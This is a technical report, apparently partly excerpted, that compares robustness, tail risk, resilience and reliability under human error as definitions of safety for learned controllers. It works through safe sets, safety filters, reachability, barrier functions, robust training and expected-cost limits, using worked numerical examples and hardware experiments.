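# Robustness, resilience, tail risk and reliability under human error as definitions of safety for learned control systems

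## What a learned controller is and four things "safe" can mean

A learned control system is a machine whose controller learns its behaviour from data or trial and error instead of following rules written by an engineer. Some robots, self-driving cars and power-grid controllers work this way. Their mistakes can injure people and wreck equipment, so buyers, regulators and the public want to know whether they are safe. "Safe" has at least four meanings in this field. An engineer who calls a car safe may mean that it withstands any disturbance in a stated range, that its worst outcomes stay rare or mild, that it recovers from events nobody anticipated, or that it avoids harm when its driver makes a mistake.

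Specialists have not settled on one of these definitions. A working group at a US National Science Foundation workshop in February 2025 tried to define safety and reported in *Science of Safe AI* (2025) that no single concise definition existed. The group's candidates ranged from a car that never exceeds the speed limit to "bad things do not happen".

### The control loop

Control engineers describe all such systems, learned or not, with the same few quantities. The *state* is everything about the machine and its surroundings that bears on what happens next: for a car, its position, speed and heading, and the grip of the road. The controller seldom has direct access to the state. It gets an *observation* from sensors, and from that it picks an *action*, such as a steering angle. Meanwhile the wind blows and the tyres wear. A *disturbance* is anything outside the controller's command that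 alters the system's inputs, dynamics or actions. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the arrangement as two equations:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k)$$

Here $k$ counts time steps, $x$ is the state, $u$ the action, $w$ the disturbance, $y$ the observation and $v$ the sensor noise. The function $f$ describes the physics, and $h$ describes what the sensors read. A *policy*, or learned controller, is a rule $u_k = \pi(y_k)$ that turns each observation into an action. The action changes the state, the sensors measure the new state, and the policy acts again, in a cycle called the *closed loop*.

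Engineers describe $w$ either as a bounded set, allowing any disturbance inside it, or as a probability distribution. Two of the four meanings of "safe" differ in which description they use. Schoellig and colleagues also include errors in the engineer's model in $w$, since a wrong estimate of the car's mass makes the car deviate from its predicted path, much as a gust would.

Requirements are expressed as constraints on states and actions, such as staying in the lane or keeping the motor below a certain temperature. A system that meets them now may still be unable to avoid breaking them later. A car heading for a wall at 100 km/h from three metres away has broken no constraint yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Control theorists therefore look for safe sets, which are sets of states that some controller can keep the system inside.

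In a closed loop, a small failure also changes the problem the controller faces next. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that must find, wash and put away a cup. Its gripper closes and misses. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grip may have suited a different cup, or the command may have come too late. Whatever the cause, a failed attempt can break something or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan.

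### How a policy learns

Engineers can train a policy to copy an expert. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, they record pairs of states and expert actions, then fit a neural network that predicts the action from the state. The expert may be a person steering a robot arm by remote control, or a slow but careful planning program that the network approximates in a fraction of the computing time.

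Reinforcement learning does without the expert. The engineer writes a reward $r$ that scores each step, and the policy tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts itself to maximise the expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(x_k, u_k)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate the method on a standard exercise in which a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it. The reward is high when the pole is upright and turning slowly and the cart is near the middle of its track. At each step the program pushes left, pushes right or does nothing. With a small probability it picks at random, since it might otherwise never find a better move. Its performance varies widely during training and can get worse for a while. If a robot could damage itself or harm others, engineers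 usually train the policy in a simulator before moving it to the hardware.

The formula scores a policy by an average, so it does not rule out crashes. A policy that crashes once in ten thousand runs and performs very well in the rest can score higher than a cautious one that never crashes. Schoellig and colleagues, in their table of methods and guarantees, list "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning that works without a model of the system.

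### Why learned policies are hard to vouch for

Aircraft engineers check flight software against written requirements, but a learned component has no complete set of them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the data as the specification. Nobody can collect data for every combination of camera image and laser scan, so the specification always has gaps, and engineers have to assume that the network does something sensible between the examples. Writing the requirement down instead is also difficult because nobody knows how to state formally, pixel by pixel, that an image contains a car.

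The gaps also have no clear boundary. Every camera image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel, so it is hard to say which new images the training data "cover". Learning methods favour common cases over rare ones, and they pick up accidental patterns from how the data were collected. One system meant to tell bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The National Academies committee compares an error rate of 5 per cent, which it calls excellent on the image-recognition test ImageNet, with the failure rates that standards allow for critical subsystems, which are below one in a billion. The comparison is loose, because a car films the same pedestrian in many frames and one misread frame is not a collision. Still, the difference is so large that the committee thinks statistical learning alone essentially cannot eliminate it, and it wants designers to plan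 for perception that will sometimes be wrong.

The third difficulty is *compounding error*, which comes from the loop itself. A cloned driver that drifts slightly to the right soon gets a view of the road that the expert, who never drifted, never recorded. It errs a little more on that unfamiliar view and drifts further. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some problems, every smooth, predictable imitator has an error in operation exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than the training data would suggest. This can happen even when the expert acts smoothly and predictably and the system is stable, in the sense that the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially fast.

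Their argument uses two possible worlds, each with its own physics and its own expert. The learner has too little data to tell which world it is in. Each expert stabilises only its own world, so a learner that copies well enough to match the data destabilises one of the two. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. When the three researchers simulated such a system, sending random commands or none at all gave larger errors at first than the learned policies did. Those errors then stopped growing and ended up smaller than those of every learned policy.

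This result describes the worst case, on systems built to be hard. Plain behaviour cloning avoids the exponential error if the expert data are varied enough, and policies that commit to several actions at a time also avoided it in the paper's experiments. If the system is unstable to begin with, however, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential error in general. The usual remedy is to go back to the expert. In DAgger (short for data aggregation), engineers run the learned policy, ask the expert what the policy should have done in the states it reached, add those answers to the data and train again.

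It is less clear how much compounding error matters on a working robot. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked why imitation-trained robots often do better when they carry out a run of actions without looking again, which many researchers explain by compounding error. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, they found that reducing compounding error made some difference, but the demonstrator's memory mattered much more, because human experts act on remembered information that the robot never recorded. They did not test whether compounding errors cause accidents, and they trained on 200 or more demonstrations per task, which keeps such errors down. Still, their results suggest that failures of a cloned policy often have causes other than compounding error.

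### Harm, hazard, risk and safety limits

Safety engineers have fixed meanings for their basic words. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards, defines *harm* as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. A robot arm that can swing hard enough to break a bone is a hazard even in an empty room; once somebody walks within reach, there is a *hazardous situation*. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the probability depends partly on whether people can get out of the way.

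*Safety* is then "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. The guide notes that the public takes "safe" to mean "free from all danger", and advises against using the word where a plainer one will do. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

Under this definition safety is a matter of degree, and how much risk is tolerable depends on who is judging and when. The National Academies committee notes that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use, and that the Wright brothers accepted risks no airline passenger would take today. Commercial jets in 2022 were extremely safe, but their risk was not zero. They had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day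 would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

A *safety limit* differs in that a system is either inside it or outside. The clearest legal version concerns nuclear reactors. The US rule *Technical specifications*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines safety limits as bounds on important process variables that protect the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, tell the regulator and wait for permission to restart. The rule also requires the operator to choose thresholds for automatic protective devices so that they correct the problem before the reactor reaches the limit. Engineers of learned controllers borrow the idea when they set a maximum speed for a robot near people or a minimum gap between two cars. Staying inside such a limit is evidence about risk, but the strength of that evidence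 depends on how well the limit tracks the harm. For example, a car can keep its distance from everything its sensors detect and still hit something they missed.

Limits and risk estimates both depend on an assumed range of conditions. This range, the *operational design domain*, consists of the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which the makers designed the system. The National Academies committee gives the example of a car that drives itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. Such a car needs a way to detect that it has left its domain, perhaps using satellite positioning to identify the road and a camera to detect fog and failing light. If the camera's software is also learned, it will sometimes fail to detect fog.

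A controller can still encounter surprises inside its domain. On a freeway on a sunny afternoon, it can meet a type of vehicle that did not exist when the engineers gathered their data. The committee calls such environments "open worlds", as opposed to closed worlds, which are fully mapped and modelled.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Thomas Dietterich used his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to sort out what can go wrong. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, listed five things that a high-stakes system must be robust to:

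1. errors by its human operators;
2. goals that people specify badly, as when a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible and the car takes the order literally, breaking laws and injuring pedestrians;
3. cyberattack;
4. errors in its model of the world;
5. aspects of the world that its model leaves out altogether.

He set the first three aside and spent the address on wrong and missing models, which he treated under two headings. *Known unknowns* are uncertain things that the system represents explicitly. For example, a car's software may have a variable for the road's grip and account for a range of possible values. *Unknown unknowns* are things for which the system has no variable. The same event can be either kind, depending on the model. Ice is an unknown unknown for a car whose engineers never considered winter driving.

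Dietterich argues that engineers cannot get rid of the second kind by building a complete model, because nobody can list all the preconditions of an action or all its consequences. To start, for example, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts, but also no potato in its tailpipe. Even a complete model would be useless in practice, because a learned model's error grows with its complexity and shrinks with the amount of data, so a model of everything would need an impossible amount of data.

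His own laboratory had encountered a harmless form of the problem. The group trained a vision system to sort stream insects into 54 categories, and it did well on test images. But real samples from streams also contain leaves, twigs and other creatures, and the system had to assign each of these to one of its 54 insect categories. When the researchers added a rule for rejecting doubtful images, the system rejected more than 20 per cent of the known insects as novel and still accepted the same share of novel objects as known insects. Vision systems have improved a great deal since. The National Academies committee nevertheless wrote in 2025 that novelty detection is never perfect, because a network learns only the features its training task required, and a new object may differ from the old ones in other features.

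### The four definitions

Suppose a commuter's car steers and brakes itself across a long bridge, and the driver must take over when the car signals. Its engineers designed it for side winds gusting up to 60 km/h.

**Robustness** means staying within safety limits under every disturbance in a stated set, called the *uncertainty set*. The engineer assumes that this set is known, but does not need to estimate how often each disturbance occurs. The car is robust if it holds its lane in every gust up to 60 km/h, from either side and at the worst possible moment. The claim does not cover stronger gusts, so its usefulness depends on how well the uncertainty set covers the disturbances the car will meet.

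An insurer would more naturally define safety by **tail risk**, which is how likely and how bad the worst outcomes are. A system is safe in this sense if its tail risk stays below an agreed level. To estimate it, the engineer assumes a probability distribution for the wind, perhaps from years of records on the bridge. A common measure is CVaR, the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 1 per cent of crossings. A car that wanders out of its lane in 50 km/h gusts fails the robustness test, but may pass this one if such gusts are rare there and the wandering seldom does damage. A perfectly robust car can still fail it if the wind often passes 60 km/h and the railing is low.

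**Resilience** is the ability to limit harm and recover after a disturbance that the design did not anticipate or could not withstand. Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry and smashes the car's front camera. The uncertainty set did not include mattresses and no wind record gives their frequency, but resilience assumes neither a set nor a distribution. A resilient car that can no longer do its job slows down, switches on its hazard lights and stops where the next driver will see it. Such an action is called a *fallback*. Resilience does require some parts to keep working, and a fallback of braking gently to a halt assumes that the brakes are undamaged.

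**Reliability under human error** is the probability that the person and the machine together avoid harm when the person acts wrongly, late or not at all. It requires some account of the operator's behaviour, such as how often drivers look away, how long they take to respond and what they do in a panic. Suppose that halfway across, the car asks the driver to take over. The driver is reading a message, looks up after nine seconds and wrenches the wheel. A car that holds its lane in any gust on the list, and would have stopped neatly after the mattress, can still hit the railing. Safety standards have long treated some of this as the designer's responsibility. The ISO/IEC guide covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but could readily have predicted from the way people behave.

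### "Robust" and "resilient" in other people's writing

Authors use these words in overlapping ways. Dietterich calls all five of his items robustness, including operator error and unmodelled events. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines robustness as operation within safe limits "even in unfamiliar settings", which covers much of what is defined above as resilience. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop listed both robustness and resilience as elements of safety against adversaries. They called a system safe if it is "resilient to adversarial perturbations", the small deliberate changes to an input that researchers use to test neural networks. Researchers usually limit the size of those changes in advance, so under the definitions above this is a claim about robustness. Gao and colleagues use robustness to mean that a robot continues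 to perform its task under disturbance, and safety to mean that risks stay within stated limits. Under their definitions, a robot that freezes whenever somebody bumps into it may be safe, but it is not robust.

From here on, robustness refers to a stated uncertainty set, and resilience refers to what happens after a disturbance that the design did not anticipate or could not withstand. When an author uses one term to mean the other, this report follows the meanings given here. None of the four definitions is specific to cyberattacks, so the report covers them under robustness when engineers have bounded what the attacker can change, and otherwise under resilience.

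## Robustness: staying within limits under every disturbance in a stated set

The best argument for defining safety as robustness is that it doesn't require probabilities. The engineers of the bridge car can call it robust without wind statistics. Probabilities of rare events are hard to estimate, and a person who tampers with a sensor does not act at a fixed rate. Small probabilities also add up over repeated steps in a closed loop. A controller that acts 50 times a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake each time, lasts about five and a half hours on average. A robust guarantee covers every future step, as long as the disturbances stay inside the uncertainty set.

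### Optimal controllers without a margin

Control theorists came to this view after trouble with a method that optimised an average. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian control (LQG), the engineer writes a linear model of the machine, describes the disturbances as random noise with a bell-curve distribution, and computes the controller with the lowest average cost. *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) describes engineers' first attempts to use LQG on realistic problems in the 1970s. In simulations of moderately rough seas, an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft concluded that engineers would need "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify what the theory produced.

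These designs had too little *stability margin*, which is the amount by which the real machine can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. In 1975 P. K. Wong, a master's student at MIT, had given some reason for optimism by proving that a related controller, which measures the whole state directly, tolerates any increase in actuator strength and a reduction of up to half. But an LQG controller has to estimate the state from noisy sensors, and *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed margins.

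The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one actuator and one sensor. Let $m$ be the actuator's true strength divided by its strength in the model, so $m = 1$ when the model is right. The loop can be stable only if both of these hold:

$$d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)\,df > 0, \qquad 1 + (1-m)\,df > 0$$

The number $d$ grows with the disturbance noise the designer assumes, and $f$ grows with the penalty on errors. If both are 100, an actuator 0.02 per cent stronger than the model makes the second expression negative, and one 1 per cent weaker makes the first negative. Either way the loop is unstable, and larger values of $d$ and $f$ shrink the margin towards zero. Doyle showed that optimality does not guarantee a margin, not that every optimal controller is fragile, so designers have to check each design. Reinforcement learning also optimises an average, so its users have the same reason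 to check.

Theorists responded by including model error in the design problem. H-infinity control, introduced in 1981, minimises the worst-case amplification of disturbances into errors. The structured singular value followed in 1982 and measures the size of the smallest combination of simultaneous model errors that can destabilise the loop.

### A safe set worked out by hand

Robust control theory defines a safe set exactly. A set $S$ is safe, or *robustly invariant*, if

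$$\text{for every } x \in S \text{ there is an allowed } u \text{ such that } f(x,u,w) \in S \text{ for every } w \in \mathcal{W},$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ is the uncertainty set. The order of the phrases matters. The controller picks its action knowing the state but not the coming disturbance, which is the standard assumption in robust control, as Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, explain.

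Take a machine whose state is a single number, its drift from where it should be:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad |u_k| \le 1, \quad |w_k| \le W$$

Left alone, the drift grows by 20 per cent per step. Suppose the safety limit is $|x| \le 5$, and try a set of the form $|x| \le c$. The hardest state is the edge, $x = c$, and the worst disturbance there is $+W$. The controller's best answer is $u = -1$, which keeps the next state inside if

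$$1.2c - 1 + W \le c \;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\; 0.2c \le 1 - W \;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\; c \le 5(1 - W)$$

The largest safe set is $|x| \le 4$ when $W = 0.2$ and $|x| \le 3$ when $W = 0.4$, so doubling the disturbance shrinks the set by a quarter. A machine at 4.5 is still within the limit of 5, but in both cases bad enough gusts will carry it past that limit whatever the controller does.

No safe set exists for large disturbances. The set must be wide enough to contain the spread that the disturbance causes in one step, so $c$ must be at least $W$, which is impossible once $W$ exceeds 5/6. Trodden and colleagues derive conditions of this kind for linear systems with many state variables. If the system is unstable, the critical disturbance size depends largely on how fast the system diverges on its own. They also apply the result to cyberattacks, where an attacker who can inject disturbances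 above the critical size can force the state out of its limits even if the operator has noticed the attack.

A safe set remains valid if the disturbances are smaller or the actuators stronger than assumed, as *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) proves.

With several state variables, nobody can guess the shape of the set, so a program has to compute it. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2016) starts from a classical procedure. The program begins with the set of all states inside the limits, deletes those from which no action keeps the next state in the set under every disturbance, and repeats this on the remaining set. In the example with $W = 0.2$, the bound goes from 5 to 4.83, 4.69 and 4.58. Each round removes a sixth of the remaining distance to 4, so the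 bound never reaches 4. Stopping early is dangerous because the set still includes states above 4, and from 4.1 the worst gusts push the machine past 5 in 13 steps.

Rungger and Tabuada fix this by computing as if the disturbances were slightly larger and stopping once a round removes no more than that extra margin. With a margin of 0.05, the example ends after nine rounds at $|x| \le 3.99$, which is a true safe set. For larger systems, the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

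### A safety filter at the boundary

Once engineers have a safe set, they can let an untrusted learned policy run inside it. A *safety filter* passes the policy's action if the next state is sure to stay in the set, and otherwise substitutes a similar action that is safe. Suppose $W = 0.2$, the machine is at 3.9, and the policy proposes $u = -0.5$. The next state could be from 3.98 to 4.38. A safe action must satisfy $1.2(3.9) + u + 0.2 \le 4$, so the filter changes the action to $-0.88$, and the next state lies between 3.6 and 4.

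This kind of filter partly answers the usual complaint that worst-case design is too cautious. Anywhere within $|x| \le 2.33$, it passes every allowed action unchanged. It permits fewer actions nearer the edge, and at exactly 4 it permits only $u = -1$. Engineers call such a filter *least restrictive*, and it can also correct a person's joystick commands. But its guarantee holds only if the real disturbances stay within the assumed $W$. If the true bound is 0.4, a machine at 4 can pass 5 in four steps even with the filter working as designed.

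### Finding safe sets for real machines

Engineers have three main ways to build a filter for a machine with complicated physics.

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* treats safety as a game between the controller and the disturbance. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, start with a function $l(x)$ that is negative wherever the machine has broken a limit. They then compute $V(x)$, the lowest value of $l$ that the machine will ever reach from $x$ if the controller plays as well as possible and the disturbance is always the worst one. In discrete time the rule is

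$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, l(x),\; \max_{u}\,\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} V\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \Big\}$$

A program applies it repeatedly on a grid of states until the values settle. The safe set is where $V \ge 0$, and the maximising $u$ is the safest action. This gives the largest safe set, up to the accuracy of the grid, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, put the practical limit for such computations at three or four state variables.

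A *control barrier function* avoids the grid. The engineer supplies a function $b(x)$ that is zero on the edge of the safe set and positive inside, and the filter restricts how fast $b$ may fall. Schoellig and colleagues give the condition as

$$b(x_{k+1}) - b(x_k) \ge -\alpha\big(b(x_k)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(r) \le r$. For robustness, the condition must hold for every $w$ in the set. In the example, take $b(x) = 4 - |x|$ and $\alpha(b) = b/2$, so that the distance to the edge can at most halve in one step. At $x = 3$ the filter allows actions up to $-0.3$, whereas a filter that only kept the next state inside the set would allow anything up to $0.2$. The barrier therefore starts correcting earlier. It is cheap to run, but finding a valid $b$ for a nonlinear machine is difficult, and the one an engineer finds usually covers only part of the largest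 safe set.

*Predictive safety filters* do most of the work while the machine runs. At every time step the filter

1. measures the state and takes the policy's proposed action;
2. searches for a plan of, say, ten actions that respects all limits and ends in a small set already known to be safe;
3. picks the plan whose first action is closest to the proposal;
4. applies that first action and starts again.

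If the model is right, the filter always has a valid plan for the next step, because it can use the rest of the old plan plus one more action inside the small set. In the example, suppose the engineer knows only that $|x| \le 1$ is safe. From 3.5, full effort brings the machine into that set within ten steps even against the worst gusts, so a ten-step filter can certify 3.5. To certify 3.95, the filter would have to plan 23 steps ahead.

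### A quadrotor that learned to fly without crashing

Fisac and colleagues tested a reachability filter on a real quadrotor that was learning to control its height. They modelled the quadrotor with two state variables, height and vertical speed, and treated everything the model left out as a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s². The limits were the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. The learned controller began with all its weights at zero, so its first action was to let the vehicle fall. As the quadrotor neared the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. At first the filter had to intervene repeatedly, which slowed the learning. After about 40 seconds the learned controller could climb by itself, and after 60 it roughly followed a path that alternated between 1.5 metres and 10 centimetres above the floor. The filter then intervened only on the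 steep descents.

In the second experiment, the program revised the uncertainty set while the quadrotor flew. It compared the measured acceleration with the model's prediction and fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate and an error band for every state. The 95 per cent band became the new disturbance bound, and recomputing the safe set took about two seconds. The first revision, based on only 10 seconds of data, was too permissive. A separate check detected that the measured disturbances kept approaching the edge of the band and kept the vehicle away from the ground until 20 seconds of data gave a better estimate. The final safe set was less restrictive than the original.

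A third flight tested what happens when the assumed set of disturbances is wrong. The researchers assumed disturbances of up to 2 m/s², then switched on a fan that blew at the quadrotor from near the floor. With the filter alone, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With the check running, the quadrotor detected the mismatch and stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

These flights support updating disturbance bounds from data, but a bound taken from a 95 per cent band holds only with some probability, so the guarantee built on it becomes probabilistic too. The fast version of the check used in flight also guarantees safety only locally, although it worked throughout these tests.

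In *Controller Design via Experimental Exploration with Robustness Guarantees*, Holicki, Scherer and Trimpe (2020) shrink the set without giving up the worst-case guarantee. Here safety means that the controller stabilises every system in the set, a requirement that reduces performance. To recover some of that performance, they divide the set into pieces. For each piece, they compute a controller that stabilises the whole set but performs best in that piece, along with a bound on how poorly it can perform there. The engineer then runs the controller on the real machine. If it performs worse than the bound, the machine cannot belong to that piece, and the engineer can discard it. They demonstrated the method on numerical examples of linear systems, assuming for simplicity that performance is measured exactly.

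Predictive filters can also fail when the stated set of disturbances is wrong. If a disturbance outside the set moves the machine to a state from which no valid plan exists, the filter's search has no solution, and it returns no action just when the machine needs one. Wabersich and Zeilinger add a second search that permits violations of the limits but penalises them. They prove that the resulting actions bring the machine back towards the region where valid plans exist, which is close to resilience. They tested the method in simulation, on a simple linear system and a vehicle.

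### Learned filters for robots with many joints

A humanoid robot with 29 joints has at least 58 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, which is too many for a grid to cover. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate $V$ or $b$. These networks can handle many more variables than a grid, but the proof of safety no longer holds. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a simulated car with a learned filter broke its limits significantly less often during training, but had no formal guarantee of staying within them.

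*FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter on such a humanoid, a Unitree G1. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object in 64 directions, ten times a second, and the filtered policy sets joint targets 50 times a second. If no action looks safe, the filter aims for the one with the smallest predicted peak harm. The robot can run the filter in real time, but the hardware tests were demonstrations without failure statistics. The filter also has no formal guarantee, because of errors in the learned network.

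Some groups have counted successes and failures on hardware. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) trained filters on synthetic warehouse data and tested them on a real delivery robot without further training. It tested each method on ten random arrangements of obstacles. The best planner without a filter succeeded in seven, and purely geometric planners in at most four. Ten runs can separate good methods from bad ones, but they give little information about rare failures. Even a method that succeeded in all ten could have a true failure rate as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

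*LEAP-CBF* (2026) reports a test in which a four-legged robot had to pass four waypoints while avoiding a small drone. In training, the simulated drone flew straight at a constant speed, but the real one kept turning at random towards the robot. The paper's new filter, trained against adversarial disturbances, had the best safety rate, and a reachability filter came second. In one run, the drone turned into the robot's path, and the robot collided with it under the reachability filter but avoided it under the new one. A reachability guarantee covers only the motion in its model, so this collision is evidence of a gap in the uncertainty set rather than a fault in the mathematics.

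Another option is to keep the physics simulator and plan with it. *Shield-Loco* (2026) puts a predictive filter around a learned walking policy that stays fixed. The filter plans five footsteps ahead, or about 150 simulation steps, and replans three times a second. An obstacle moving at 1.5 metres per second travels half a metre between plans, so the filter works less well in fast-moving surroundings.

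Filters can also reduce a policy's performance. A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter overrides. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains each policy with the same filter it will use in operation, so that the policy learns tactics that seldom trigger a correction.

### Robustness in training

Engineers can also train the policy itself for the worst case. The standard mathematical form of reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, rewards and a probability for each possible next state. In a *robust Markov decision process* the engineer does not know those probabilities exactly, only that they belong to a set $\mathcal{P}$, and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

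$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(x_k,u_k)\right]$$

Suppose a delivery robot can take an icy shortcut, worth 10 points if it stays upright and −100 if it falls, or a dry detour that is always worth 3. The chance of falling on the shortcut is between 1 and 10 per cent. At 1 per cent the shortcut is worth 8.9 points on average, and at 10 per cent it is worth −1. The max-min policy takes the detour because 3 is better than the shortcut's worst average of −1.

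Limiting the worst-case average over a set of probabilities is a weaker guarantee than an invariant set, because it still only limits an average. (CVaR is also a worst-case average, taken over a set of reweighted probabilities.) To solve the problem step by step, engineers usually let the worst probabilities vary independently from state to state. This makes the result more pessimistic, since real ice is not always thickest where the robot steps.

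*Domain randomisation* is easier and more common. The simulator draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction and delay for each training run, and the policy maximises its average reward over all the draws. If the robot's chance of falling is drawn evenly between 1 and 10 per cent, the shortcut is worth 3.95 on average, and the policy takes it. Randomised training therefore does not protect a policy against the worst conditions it encounters in training.

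*Adversarial training* comes closer to the max-min objective. A second policy, the adversary, chooses disturbances within the stated set and earns reward when the first policy does badly. The two train in turn. Because the adversary is also learned, a controller can look robust when its adversary was merely poor. Errors in the simulator also affect all these methods. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, notes that policies trained in simulation may fail on real hardware because the physics differ.

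### Measuring robustness

The simplest measure of robustness is *worst-case return*, the lowest total reward over all disturbances in the set. Testing can only give an upper bound on it, because a search may miss the worst disturbance.

A second measure is the largest bound on the disturbance for which some controller can still complete a given task from a given starting state. Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications*, call this number "resilience", though under the definitions used here it measures robustness. If the machine in the example starts at $x = 3$ and has to stay within its limits over a long run, the number is 0.4. They also define an *effort metric*, the weakest actuator that is sufficient for a given disturbance. For the same start and $W = 0.2$, the machine needs an actuator of strength 0.8.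 Ait Si and colleagues compute both numbers exactly for linear systems with linear controllers. For nonlinear systems they use sampled scenarios, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

Many tasks have timing requirements that a simple limit cannot express. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for writing them. In one of El Mabsout's examples, an oven may exceed 400 °F, provided it drops below that within one second and stays there for at least ten. A *robustness score* measures how far a run is from breaking the rule. For the requirement $|x| < 200$ the score is $200 - |x|$, so a run at 150 scores 50 and one at 210 scores −10. If the requirement must always hold, the score of a run is its lowest value over time. A policy can train on these scores directly. But the scores depend on the units, so a margin of 50 degrees and a margin of 50 centimetres are not comparable. A good score on one run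 also does not show how the policy would handle disturbances that did not occur in it.

*Formal verification* covers all of them by proof. The one-number machine shows how this works for a neural network. Suppose training has produced the controller

$$u = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The task is to prove that the machine stays in $|x| \le 4$ when $W = 0.2$. A crude calculation adds up the ranges: $1.2x$ lies within ±4.8, $u$ within ±1 and $w$ within ±0.2, so the next state lies within ±6. The proof fails, although the controller is safe, because the sum ignores the fact that $u$ always pushes against $x$.

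The verifier then splits the states at −1 and 1, where the two ReLU units switch on. Between 1 and 4 the action is always −1, so the next state lies between 0 and 4. Between −1 and 1 the crude sum is enough to keep the next state within ±2.4, and the remaining piece mirrors the first. Three short calculations therefore prove that the next state stays inside the set for infinitely many states and disturbances. With $n$ such units there can be up to $2^n$ pieces, so practical verifiers combine rough bounds with as little splitting as possible.

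The proof applies only to the equation and the stated $W$. With $W = 0.4$, the state can move from 4 to 4.2 under the same controller, so the verifier would have to use the smaller set $|x| \le 3$.

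## Tail risk: limiting how bad the worst outcomes are

Engineers who define safety by tail risk accept that no controller can rule out every failure. Nobody knows the strongest gust that will ever cross the commuter's bridge, and a bell-curve model of the wind sets no upper limit on it. Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety* that a system with unbounded disturbances will almost surely leave any bounded set if it runs for long enough. Under such a model, engineers can't give a robust guarantee that the car will stay in its lane, but they can estimate how often it will leave and how much harm will follow.

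Designers could assume a very high maximum wind speed and design for that, but the car might then be unable to cross on most days. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a self-driving car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. They accept worst-case design for low-level tasks such as following a planned path, but find it too cautious for many others. They also find averages inadequate, since few passengers would be reassured to hear that their car does not crash on average. Measures of tail risk lie between worst-case design and averages. They allow the car to cross in a wind that could conceivably blow it over, provided that bad crossings are rare and mild enough.

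### Four ways to limit a random cost

All these measures require harm to be expressed as a number. The engineer defines a *cost signal*, which assigns a cost to each time step, such as 1 whenever the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The cost $C$ of an *episode*, one complete run of the task, is the sum of the costs of its steps. Conditions vary between episodes, so $C$ is random.

The usual limit in reinforcement learning is an *expected-cost constraint*, $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$, where $d$ is a budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, show how much it can miss. Take a budget of 25 and a policy that costs nothing in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other 10. The mean is

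$$\frac{90 \times 0 + 10 \times 100}{100} = 10,$$

well within the budget, although one episode in ten costs four times as much as the budget allows.

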